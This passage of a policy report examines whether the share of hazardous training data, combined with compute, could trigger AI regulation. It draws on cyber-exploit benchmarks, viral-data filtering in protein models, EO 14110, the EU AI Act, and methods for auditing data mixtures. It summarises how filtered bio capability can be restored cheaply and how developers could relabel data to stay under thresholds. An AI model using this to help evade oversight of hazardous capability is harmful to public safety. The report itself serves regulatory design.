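The number of domain tokens is not enough on its own to predict capability either. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues' smallest model was trained on about 100 billion tokens of biographies in the long training run and still learned almost none of them. Their 410-million-parameter model saw each biography about 200 times at a share of 20%, and its knowledge of them stayed near zero. At a share of 40%, it reached 80% after seeing each one only about 100 times, because the biographies had less competition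 from other data.

A regulator therefore needs the share, the number of domain tokens and the size of the model. The AI Office can already request the number of parameters and the total number of tokens, so it is missing only the share.

### A cybersecurity specialist and a general model

Microsoft's specialized security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview offer a rough test of whether a domain share predicts capability in a real hazardous domain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a general-purpose model and initially restricted it to selected partners because it was so good at hacking.

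Both companies have reported results on *ExploitGym* (2026), a test based on 898 real software flaws that developers have since fixed. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run forbidden commands, and retrieve a secret code as proof. The specialist's scores come from its model card, Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026).

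| Target | Tasks | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 0 | 107 |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 185 | 0 | 38 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 898 | 0 | 157 |

A regulator who ranked the two models by how specialised their training looked would have put them in the wrong order. The comparison is not fair, though. Microsoft ran its model with a simple command-line tool, while *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes running Mythos Preview with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software, for up to two hours per task. Microsoft also tested the released version of its model, which it had trained to refuse offensive work such as deploying malware and to be cautious with ambiguous requests, so some of the zeros may be refusals.

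Refusals probably don't explain the whole result. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which asks models to exploit flaws in web applications, so it must attempt at least some attacks. It is also a small model that uses only five billion of its 137 billion parameters for each token, and its compute depends on the smaller number. By the usual formula, it would have to train on more than 300 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In this case, low compute predicted the result better than heavy specialisation did.

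Microsoft's best-known result for the model concerns a different skill, finding inputs that trigger flaws. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reports that MDASH scored 96% on CyberGym, a test of that skill. MDASH is a system in which MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles most tasks and passes the hardest ones to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. The 96% figure counts any crash as a success, and the score falls to 86.3% when the system has to submit a single answer that matches the known flaw.

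Before Microsoft replaced most of the models in MDASH with the new one, the system scored 88.4% on the more generous measure. The specialised security data may well have contributed to the improvement, but nobody can tell from these figures how much. Giving the same tests to the base model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, would be more informative, because the new model differs from it mainly in the data and training that Microsoft added.

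### How Mythos Preview learned to write exploits

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and add that the improvements that help the model fix software flaws also help it exploit them.

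The change from the previous model was abrupt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 15 of the ExploitGym tasks. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. In another test on 41 known flaws in V8, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the standard setup.

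Some of what Mythos Preview did can't have come straight from its training data. It found flaws that nobody had reported, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of the V8 test, on an exploit that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried it out, even though Lee says there was no public information on the technique.

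The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview and found that it improved on earlier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. These results confirm the skill but don't show where it came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports large gains on many kinds of test, as one would expect if the improvement was general.

Anthropic's account is plausible, but it doesn't specify the domain share, and neither does OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra. A company could sincerely say that it didn't train a model to write exploits even if it had used a lot of security writing, vulnerable code and debugging practice. Without the proportions, outsiders can't check whether the share of security material grew between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

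### When general ability matters more

If Anthropic's account is right, it supports a wider objection to domain shares, which is that dangerous skills in the most capable models may depend mainly on general reasoning and post-training. Pretraining data would still supply the raw knowledge, but every large model would have been trained on enough text about computers, and models would differ in how well they use that knowledge. The share of cybersecurity text would then be of little use to a regulator, because it would barely vary between models or would vary for reasons unrelated to capability.

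Cybersecurity is especially hard to separate from other domains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists attack and defence skills as an example of abilities so intertwined that filtering may not be able to remove one without the other. It also lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved as harmless, and cites a test in which one filtering method didn't work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models. The filtering experiments described above used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, except for Anthropic's, whose size the company gave only as "medium". None of them tested a model that could infer missing facts as well as the leading models can.

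The objection is strong for hacking and much weaker for specialised biological models. A protein model learns statistical patterns in amino acid sequences, and its skill with one group of proteins depends on having seen similar ones. It can't read a textbook or reason through a problem in words. To test this dependence on training data, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed all viral proteins from the data, and in the strictest version they also removed close relatives of those proteins.

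One of their tests measures how well a model can predict the effect of a mutation, by comparing the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results. A perfect match scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, their scores changed as follows:

| Proteins tested | Gain with all the data | Gain without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
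| Non-viral | About 0.23 | About 0.23 |

Without the viral data, the models kept 99% of the benefit of scaling on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, because laboratories had produced only 31 suitable sets of viral measurements. Still, in clear contrast to Mythos Preview, larger models got much better on the proteins they had data for, but their general improvement made up for only part of the missing viral data.

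Developers of biological models already act on this by leaving viral data out of training. Maiwald and colleagues note that the public version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins, which made it substantially worse at predicting mutations in viruses but hardly affected it otherwise. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore uses Evo 2 to study how well filtering still limits a model's capabilities after someone trains it on the missing sequences.

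Even in biology, the categories have to be fairly narrow. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. The ability to predict mutations in influenza's family hardly changed. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so there was more ability to lose there. Two developers could therefore report the same share of viral data and have models with quite different skills, depending on which viruses they included.

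A low viral share also describes only the model that the developer releases. Maiwald and colleagues spent at most $79 on computing time to restore the lost performance of their largest model, and its performance on other proteins fell slightly. Anyone who has the weights and the right sequences could do the same.

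## Setting a trigger that combines data and compute

The main precedent for combining data and compute is a clause in the White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", meaning strings of DNA, RNA or protein, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

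A company that crossed either threshold had to supply information but did not need permission to continue. It had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the company also had to report the results of any it had run on biological weapons or on finding and exploiting software flaws. The order therefore covered hacking as well as biology, but it set no lower threshold for models trained on security data.

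The order gives no reason for the figure of 10^23. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the lower threshold meant more oversight for biological models than for general ones. CSET described the worry that someone could use a biological design tool, a model that predicts or designs molecules, to create a new pathogen or toxin, or to get a dangerous sequence past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

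The 10^23 threshold for biological models probably reflects the size of the models that existed. Biological sequence models were far smaller than language models, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all. In an early version of Heim and Koessler's paper, from April 2024, Heim notes that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 and that one appeared to have passed the biological threshold. Both thresholds were therefore close to the compute used for the largest models of their kind. Setting thresholds this way is reasonable for picking out new models, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10^23, and Heim had some disagreements with the biological threshold.

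### Which models the order covered

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compares the threshold with data on nearly a hundred models. Only one, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, clearly exceeded it. Training its 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed the model, so a US reporting rule would probably not have covered it.

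More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The compute used for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, and at that pace many new models would have crossed the threshold within about a year. Most of the models in the dataset were free to download.

The word "primarily" caused more trouble than the compute threshold. Epoch AI takes it to mean a majority of the training data. On that reading, the order's biological threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, although it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and its training data included large protein and DNA databases. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's databases hold about seven billion protein sequences averaging 200 amino acids each, which is 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per amino acid. A general model trained on 10 trillion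 tokens with 10^25 operations could include all of these sequences, and they would make up only 14% of its data. Neither threshold would cover that model, because it would use too little compute for the general one and too small a share of biological data for the other.

"Primarily" could also mean the largest single category rather than a majority, or it could apply only to the last stage of training. Epoch AI mentions a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins, although its training overall was mainly on ordinary text. "Biological sequence data" is ambiguous too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) paraphrases it as "primarily genetic sequence data", which, taken literally, might exclude proteins and therefore xTrimoPGLM.

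### After the order

The Commerce Department never settled these questions. Its proposal for a permanent system, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), kept the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked President Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. His replacement order set no training thresholds and required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's.

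California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a single threshold of 10^26 operations regardless of the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels, from 2026, cover a specific domain, but they would control who can obtain the most sensitive data and include no trigger based on a model's compute. The order's clause is therefore still the clearest example of a rule that combines data and compute.

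### Annex XIII of the AI Act

The EU has a more flexible instrument. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure by which the Commission may designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces all seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
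- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

Biology appears once, in the criterion on inputs and outputs, which gives "biological sequences" as an example of a specific type of input or output. The Commission could cite this criterion against a language model that reads and writes protein sequences. The criterion would be less helpful for a model trained on many virology papers, because those are ordinary text.

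Under the Act's recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the European Commission should base a designation on an overall assessment of the criteria. But the Commission has also written that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models behind AI agents, so one criterion can apparently decide a designation. There is no obvious reason the data couldn't do so in another case.

A bigger obstacle for specialised models is that the Commission must find capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general models. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, proposes measuring this by combining the results of many varied benchmarks into a few numbers. A model superb at virology but mediocre at everything else would score badly on such a measure. Annex XIII is better suited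 to a model that nearly matches the most advanced ones with less compute. It also applies only to general-purpose models, which most likely excludes models trained purely on sequences.

There is no official public record of the Commission having designated a model this way by December 2026. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed these experts only on 1 June 2026. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

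The European Commission may be able to write a domain trigger without waiting for a new law. It can amend the criteria in Annex XIII, and it has said that it might adjust the 10^25 threshold or introduce additional ones. Respondents to its consultation on the guidelines for general-purpose models disagreed about whether compute is enough. The *GPAI Consultation* response from FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit research institution, objects to compute as the sole criterion and points to the longer list in Annex XIII. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls data "far less reliable" than compute as a proxy for capability, because quality matters more than volume. That is a fair objection to counting tokens, but it doesn't apply to domain shares, which measure neither volume nor quality.

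### Three rules and four models

Suppose a regulator could choose a trigger freely. Three simple candidates are:

- a **compute rule**, which flags any model above 10^25 FLOP
- a **majority rule**, which flags a model above 10^23 FLOP if its domain share is over 50%
- a **domain-compute rule**, which flags a model if its domain share multiplied by its training compute is over 10^23 FLOP

The compute rule comes from the EU, and the majority rule is Epoch AI's reading of the order's biological clause. The domain-compute rule is an illustration. Domain compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of domain tokens. It measures roughly how much computation the developer used to train on the hazardous material.

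The table applies the rules to four invented models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Domain share | Domain compute (FLOP) | Compute rule | Majority rule | Domain-compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General frontier model | 3 × 10^26 | 0.1% | 3 × 10^23 | Flag | No flag | Flag |
| Mid-sized general model | 5 × 10^24 | 0.1% | 5 × 10^21 | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Specialist | 2 × 10^23 | 80% | 1.6 × 10^23 | No flag | Flag | Flag |
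| Mid-sized model with the specialist's training on top | 5.2 × 10^24 | About 3% | 1.65 × 10^23 | No flag | No flag | Flag |

A developer makes the last model by training the mid-sized one further, with the same mixture and amount of compute as the specialist. This adds 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of domain compute to the existing 5 × 10^21. Domain compute is then 3.2% of the new total of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

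This model is probably more worrying than the specialist. Its developer used as much compute on the hazardous domain, and it also has the mid-sized model's general abilities. The majority rule flags only the specialist, because trillions of tokens of earlier text reduce the hazardous domain's share of this model's training data.

A regulator could fix the majority rule by applying it to each training stage separately. The added stage is 80% hazardous and took more than 10^23 FLOP, so the rule would flag it. But this wouldn't help if the developer spread the hazardous data over the whole run. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, with 40% of its tokens from a hazardous domain, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither the compute rule nor the majority rule flags it. Its domain compute is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times the 10^23 threshold. The general model whose training data includes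 every known protein has a domain compute of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the total compute used to train xTrimoPGLM.

Domain compute treats diluted and concentrated data alike. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, small models learned almost nothing from material that made up too little of their training, however often they saw it. The domain-compute rule will therefore flag some models that never absorbed the material. It also ignores general ability. If the frontier model's share were 0.03%, its domain compute would be 9 × 10^22 and the rule would not flag it, though it would be hardly less capable. The domain-compute rule only makes sense alongside the compute rule, with a model flagged if it meets either one.

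### Where the line falls

The share that raises a flag under the domain-compute rule is 10^23 divided by the training compute, so it falls as models grow.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Domain share needed for a flag |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 50% |
| 10^24 | 10% |
| 5 × 10^24 | 2% |
| 10^25 | 1% |
| 10^26 | 0.1% |

This makes measurement easier. Classifiers have great trouble telling a share of 0.09% from one of 0.11%, but that difference matters only for models near 10^26 FLOP, which the compute rule has already flagged. For the smaller models that the domain-compute rule is meant to find, a corrected estimate should usually be good enough to tell whether the share is above about 1%.

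The threshold depends heavily on how broadly the regulator defines the domain. Health made up 6.5% of the web text that Wettig and colleagues classified. If the domain were "health", a general model with that share would meet the trigger at about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That would include many models that nobody has a reason to single out. The 10^23 figure is usable only for a subfield that is rare in ordinary text.

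A domain compute threshold of 10^23 may also be far too high for small models. Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash uses five billion parameters for each token, so Microsoft would have to train it on about 3.3 trillion tokens of security data to reach the threshold. It may have used much less, in which case the rule would miss a model apparently built for cybersecurity. That might not matter much, since the model solved none of the ExploitGym tasks.

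Protein models are a more serious gap. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered model's ability to predict viral proteins with at most 1.3 billion tokens of further training. That is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula, over 4,000 times below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold for viral sequences, but one low enough to catch retraining on that scale would also catch a great deal of ordinary laboratory work. Controls on the most sensitive data, like those Bloomfield and colleagues propose, seem more promising for these models.

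The rule would also do little to shorten the regulator's queue of the largest models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, about half of the 165 forecast above 10^25. If all 165 had a share of 0.1%, the domain-compute rule would pick out those 81, but so would a plain threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Shares can help to order the queue only if they differ a lot between large models, and developers publish too little for anyone to know whether they do.

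### Medical and defensive models

Most developers who train on a lot of biological data are trying to cure diseases or breed better crops. A trigger based on data doesn't distinguish them from the few who have other aims. The order's clause didn't either, since it treated a model of yeast enzymes the same as a model of influenza.

Narrower categories would remove many of these false alarms. According to Epoch AI, about 2% of the sequences in UniProtKB, a major protein database, are viral. Suppose a developer trained a model as large as xTrimoPGLM on that database's mix, and viral sequences made up 2% of the tokens. The model's domain compute would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP if the domain were biology, which is above the 10^23 threshold, but 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP if the domain were viruses, which is below it.

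One response is to set a lower compute threshold for the narrower category. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds below the frontier as the most cautious option but warns that they may create unnecessary burdens.

Narrowing the category does little to exclude models for vaccine design or software security. Designing vaccines requires data on dangerous viruses, and a model that repairs security flaws has to learn what they look like. Exempting models with a medical or defensive purpose would be a mistake, because other people could use the same skills to cause harm, whatever the developer intended. Developers could also easily claim the exemption.

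The AI Act suggests a better approach. Under Article 52, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission decides whether to accept the argument. A developer with a flagged medical model could do the same by submitting test results or showing that only vetted laboratories can use the model. If the developer later released a similar model, the regulator could accept much of the earlier evidence, saving both sides work.

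### Relabelling and later stages

Any trigger gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Cutting compute usually weakens the model, as Heim and Koessler point out, but reclassifying a virology paper as medicine, or an attack tool as general source code, doesn't. Much of this wouldn't be dishonest, since many documents fit two categories and a developer would naturally pick the one with less paperwork.

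The regulator has to define the categories, and ideally supply a reference classifier and a rule for borderline documents. Otherwise, the developer that labels its data most carefully will report the highest share in those categories and face the most questions.

If the trigger covers only pretraining, developers could also move hazardous material to a later, shorter stage. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on tasks about DNA, RNA and proteins. More fine-tuning kept improving their performance on the kinds of problem they had trained on, while performance on unfamiliar biological problems peaked early and then fell. A short final stage can therefore produce the kind of narrow skill a domain trigger is meant to detect, and a trigger that excluded that stage would miss the cause.

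Heim disagrees with counting later stages, at least for compute thresholds. Companies offer fine-tuning as a service, and customers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring and reporting every instance would be burdensome. Heim accepts that certain fine-tuned models might warrant a report but thinks the criterion should not be the added compute. A domain trigger could provide another criterion. Fine-tuning a model on a large body of virology would require a report, but fine-tuning it on customer-service transcripts would not, because that would add almost nothing to its domain compute.

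Domain compute is harder to game than a share in this respect, because it is summed across training stages. Moving data between stages doesn't change the total, and neither does padding the mixture with general text, which lowers the share. This holds only if the total includes training by every company that works on the model. Otherwise, two companies could split the work and both stay under the threshold. The AI Act already has a similar gap, since most companies that modify somebody else's model don't have to file a summary.

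A developer can still reduce domain compute by training a smaller model or by using fewer, better documents. A smaller model is usually less capable, so Heim and Koessler's argument partly applies. Choosing better documents doesn't reduce capability and may even improve the model. No trigger that counts tokens or operations can prevent this, which is one more reason to test models.

### What a flag should lead to

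*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, because compute is too loosely related to risk. The same applies to domain compute, perhaps more strongly, because the classifier adds its own uncertainty. A ban or an automatic delay would punish vaccine developers for their subject and give everyone a strong motive to relabel their data. A flag that requires a few weeks of answering questions is much easier to tolerate, even when it is wrong.

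The early version of Heim and Koessler's paper separates the decision about which models a set of rules covers from the decision about what those rules require of a particular model. Domain compute is passable for the first decision, though disputes over categories make it less predictable than a FLOP count. It is unsuitable for the second, which should depend on how people will use the model and how it performs in tests.

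The abandoned US rule had a workable sequence. Every quarter, a company would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security of any model above the line that it was training or planned to train in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. For a domain flag, the questions might be:

- Which subfields does the material come from, and why did the developer include it?
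- At which stage did the model train on it, and how much of it was synthetic?
- Who will be able to use the model, and will anyone be able to download the weights?
- Which dangerous skills has the developer already tested for?

If the answers are reassuring and the model is weak, the regulator can stop there. Otherwise it should test the model, using the flag to decide what to test. A language model trained on a lot of virology should be tested for practical biological knowledge, a protein model should be tested on viral proteins, and a security model should be made to attempt real exploits. Where possible, the testers should use a version that doesn't refuse, so that they don't mistake refusal for inability. They should also run the same tests on the version from before the specialised stage. If the two do equally well, the hazardous data probably added little, and the developer has a good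 argument for ending the review.

Kolt and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which government specialists who receive a report about a national security risk could propose further evaluations. The EU's AI Office has the necessary legal powers for general-purpose models. It can demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

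If the tests reveal a dangerous skill, the regulator might require the developer to restrict access, monitor how people use the model or protect the weights more carefully. In the worst cases, the regulator might have grounds to stop a release, but only because of what the model can do.

Timing matters most for models that anyone will be able to download, since their developers can't recall them. Flagging these models at release, when the EU's public summary is due, is too late. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in another study from the Commission's collection, propose that developers notify the regulator of a large model when they commit the resources for pretraining. A developer could report its planned data mixture at the same point and correct the figures when training ends, which would leave time for tests before the weights are public. Continued pretraining would need its own notice,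 because the company doing it may not have existed when the original developer filed.

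## Checking whether a reported mixture is true

A trigger based on domain shares gives developers a reason to understate them, so a regulator needs a way to check what they report. A developer might leave fields blank, misstate the shares in its dataset, or describe the dataset correctly but train the model on something else. An official can find blank fields by reading the form. Checking the shares requires access to the data, and showing that the developer used that data requires evidence from the training run or the model.

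The EU mostly checks the form itself, which the European Commission expects developers to fill in accurately and in good faith. The AI Office can request corrections, but it doesn't check for individual works. If the template ever included domain shares, the office might be allowed to check them with a random sample, since that wouldn't involve searching for anyone's work.

### What a tokenizer reveals

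Outsiders can learn something about a hidden mixture from the model's tokenizer. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most common adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then repeats this tens of thousands of times. The result is a list of merges in the order they were made, which even secretive companies often publish so that customers can estimate what their queries will cost.

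Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from this list:

1. They choose categories, such as English and code, and collect sample text for each.
2. They apply the merges to the samples in order, counting how often every pair occurs in each category at each step.
3. For each merge, they write down that the chosen pair must have been at least as common in the whole mixture as any other pair.
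4. They have a computer find the shares that come closest to satisfying all these conditions at once. An exact fit is usually impossible, because the samples differ a little from the real training text.

An invented example shows how quickly the conditions narrow the answer. Suppose three pairs occur this often per 1,000 pairs of characters:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
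| Two spaces | 2 | 40 |
| "i" and "n" | 25 | 10 |

Let α be the share of English. If the tokenizer's first merge was "t" and "h", that pair must have been at least as common as two spaces:

30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 2α + 40(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 55.6%. If the second merge was two spaces, that pair must have been at least as common as "i" and "n":

2α + 40(1 − α) ≥ 25α + 10(1 − α)

This gives α ≤ 56.6%, so two merges have already fixed the share to within a percentage point.

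Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. With five broad kinds of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, compared with 20 for random guessing. The method relies on differences in vocabulary and style, which are smaller within English than between languages, and probably smaller still between virology and the rest of biology. With an error of even 1.3 points, the method could detect a share of 40% but not one of 0.1%.

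The sample text also has to resemble the real data. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from 0.015 points to about 1.7.

A more basic limit is that the tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. Meta reported that its first Llama model trained on 4.5% books and about 82% web text. Hayase and colleagues used the tokenizer to estimate 23.1% books and 11.3% web text, and they suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own, so most of the merge list reflects OpenAI's data. A developer who specialises an existing model also normally keeps its tokenizer, in which case the merge list contains no information about the added data.

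Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, give finer detail with a newer method. They estimate how common each token was from its position in the vocabulary, since common tokens tend to enter early. They learn the relation between position and frequency from text they have, then apply it to a tokenizer whose data is hidden. Their best average errors were about 3% of the true value. In tests with web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics, errors averaged between 6% and 24%, depending on which known text they had learned from. One could in principle add up the estimates for virology terms, but many technical words are too rare to have a token of their own. The estimates also still describe the tokenizer's data, which may differ from the model's training data.

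Other methods infer the training mixture from text the model generates. *Data Proportion Detection*, covered in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, combines the mix of subjects in that text with a data mixing law. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) allows for a model generating code more or less often than code appeared in its training data, but assumes that the generated code resembles the training code. These methods test the model rather than its tokenizer, but they are weak as an audit because the developer controls the model's output. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses may generate very little text about virology, even if its training data contained a lot of it.

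### Testing for documents and collections

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular document. Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text they haven't seen, so the tester looks for an unusually low loss on the document. But a model can also have a low loss on a document it hasn't seen if the text is easy to predict.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an unusually well controlled experiment on this. They reran the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, with extra documents inserted. They chose these documents from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, tossing a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's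 own, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

Even with this ideal comparison, their main test identified only 3.8% of the new documents the model had seen once, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen ones. A refined version found 8.8%. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing. The test caught most papers, however, once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times.

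Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, which tested models of up to one billion parameters. In practical settings, their test scored a training document higher than an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Testing a whole collection, known as dataset inference, works much better because small differences add up. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An outsider wouldn't have their ideal comparison model, but they needed only 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in a different order. They needed 87 when the comparison was the version of OLMo from before the final stage. Most of the effect remained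 after the usual post-training.

Matched pairs are harder to get in a real investigation. The coin tosses guaranteed a fair comparison, but an investigator has to find similar documents that the developer definitely didn't use. A regulator might manage this for a restricted pathogen dataset by withholding a random part of it from everyone. If a developer denied using the dataset, the regulator could compare the model's loss on the released and withheld records. The regulator would need the model's token probabilities, from public weights or a suitable interface, and preferably a similar model for comparison.

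A positive result would show that the developer trained on at least part of the collection, but not whether the collection made up 0.1% or 40% of the data. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since the developer might have used only a few of the records. An investigator also can't work out a domain's share by testing documents from every subject and adding up the positives. *LLMSurgeon* points out that such tests are more accurate in some domains than others, which would distort the total.

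A side result from Banaei and colleagues may be more useful to a safety regulator. Research papers that they never inserted into the training data also became easier for the model to predict, by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is the usual unit of loss), evidently because the model had learned from other papers of the same kind. Papers that they did insert improved by only about 0.023 more. This makes it harder to prove that a developer copied a particular paper, but the general improvement is roughly what a regulator looking for specialisation wants to detect. If a model got much better at predicting unseen virology papers during a late training stage, a developer who had reported no virology in that stage would need to explain why.

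A related test could help detect undeclared base models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a record of the order in which one model saw its training data to test whether another model derives from it. The tester doesn't need access to token probabilities, because repeated queries can approximate them. In an experiment with OLMo-7B, this took up to 16 queries for each of three million passages, or as many as 48 million queries in total, which a company offering a model online would probably notice.

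### Reading a random sample

An auditor with access to the dataset can check its shares much more directly, by reading documents chosen at random. The number to read is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected share, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard value for 95% confidence. To confirm a 30% share to within three percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.03², or about 900 documents. The table assumes that an expert spends two minutes on each document.

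| Reported share | Margin of error | Documents | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 points | About 1,000 | 34 hours |
| 30% | 3 points | About 900 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 0.2 points | About 9,500 | 317 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | About 96,000 | 3,200 hours |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so 900 documents are enough whether the developer has a million or ten billion. Once an auditor has the data, one expert can confirm a high concentration in less than a week.

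Measuring a low share requires reading many documents, but an auditor often only needs to know that the share is below the trigger. Under the domain-compute rule, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is flagged if its virology share reaches 2%. If 149 random documents contain no virology, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share is under 2%. A developer whose true share was 0.1% would pass this test 86% of the time, and if a virology document did turn up, the auditor could read more documents.

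When an auditor needs the exact size of a small share, they can read about 1,000 documents flagged by a classifier instead of 96,000 random ones. The auditor should choose and test the classifier, because a developer could pick one that misses many relevant documents.

To measure a share of tokens instead of documents, an auditor can pick random positions in the token stream and read the passage around each. This samples documents in proportion to their length.

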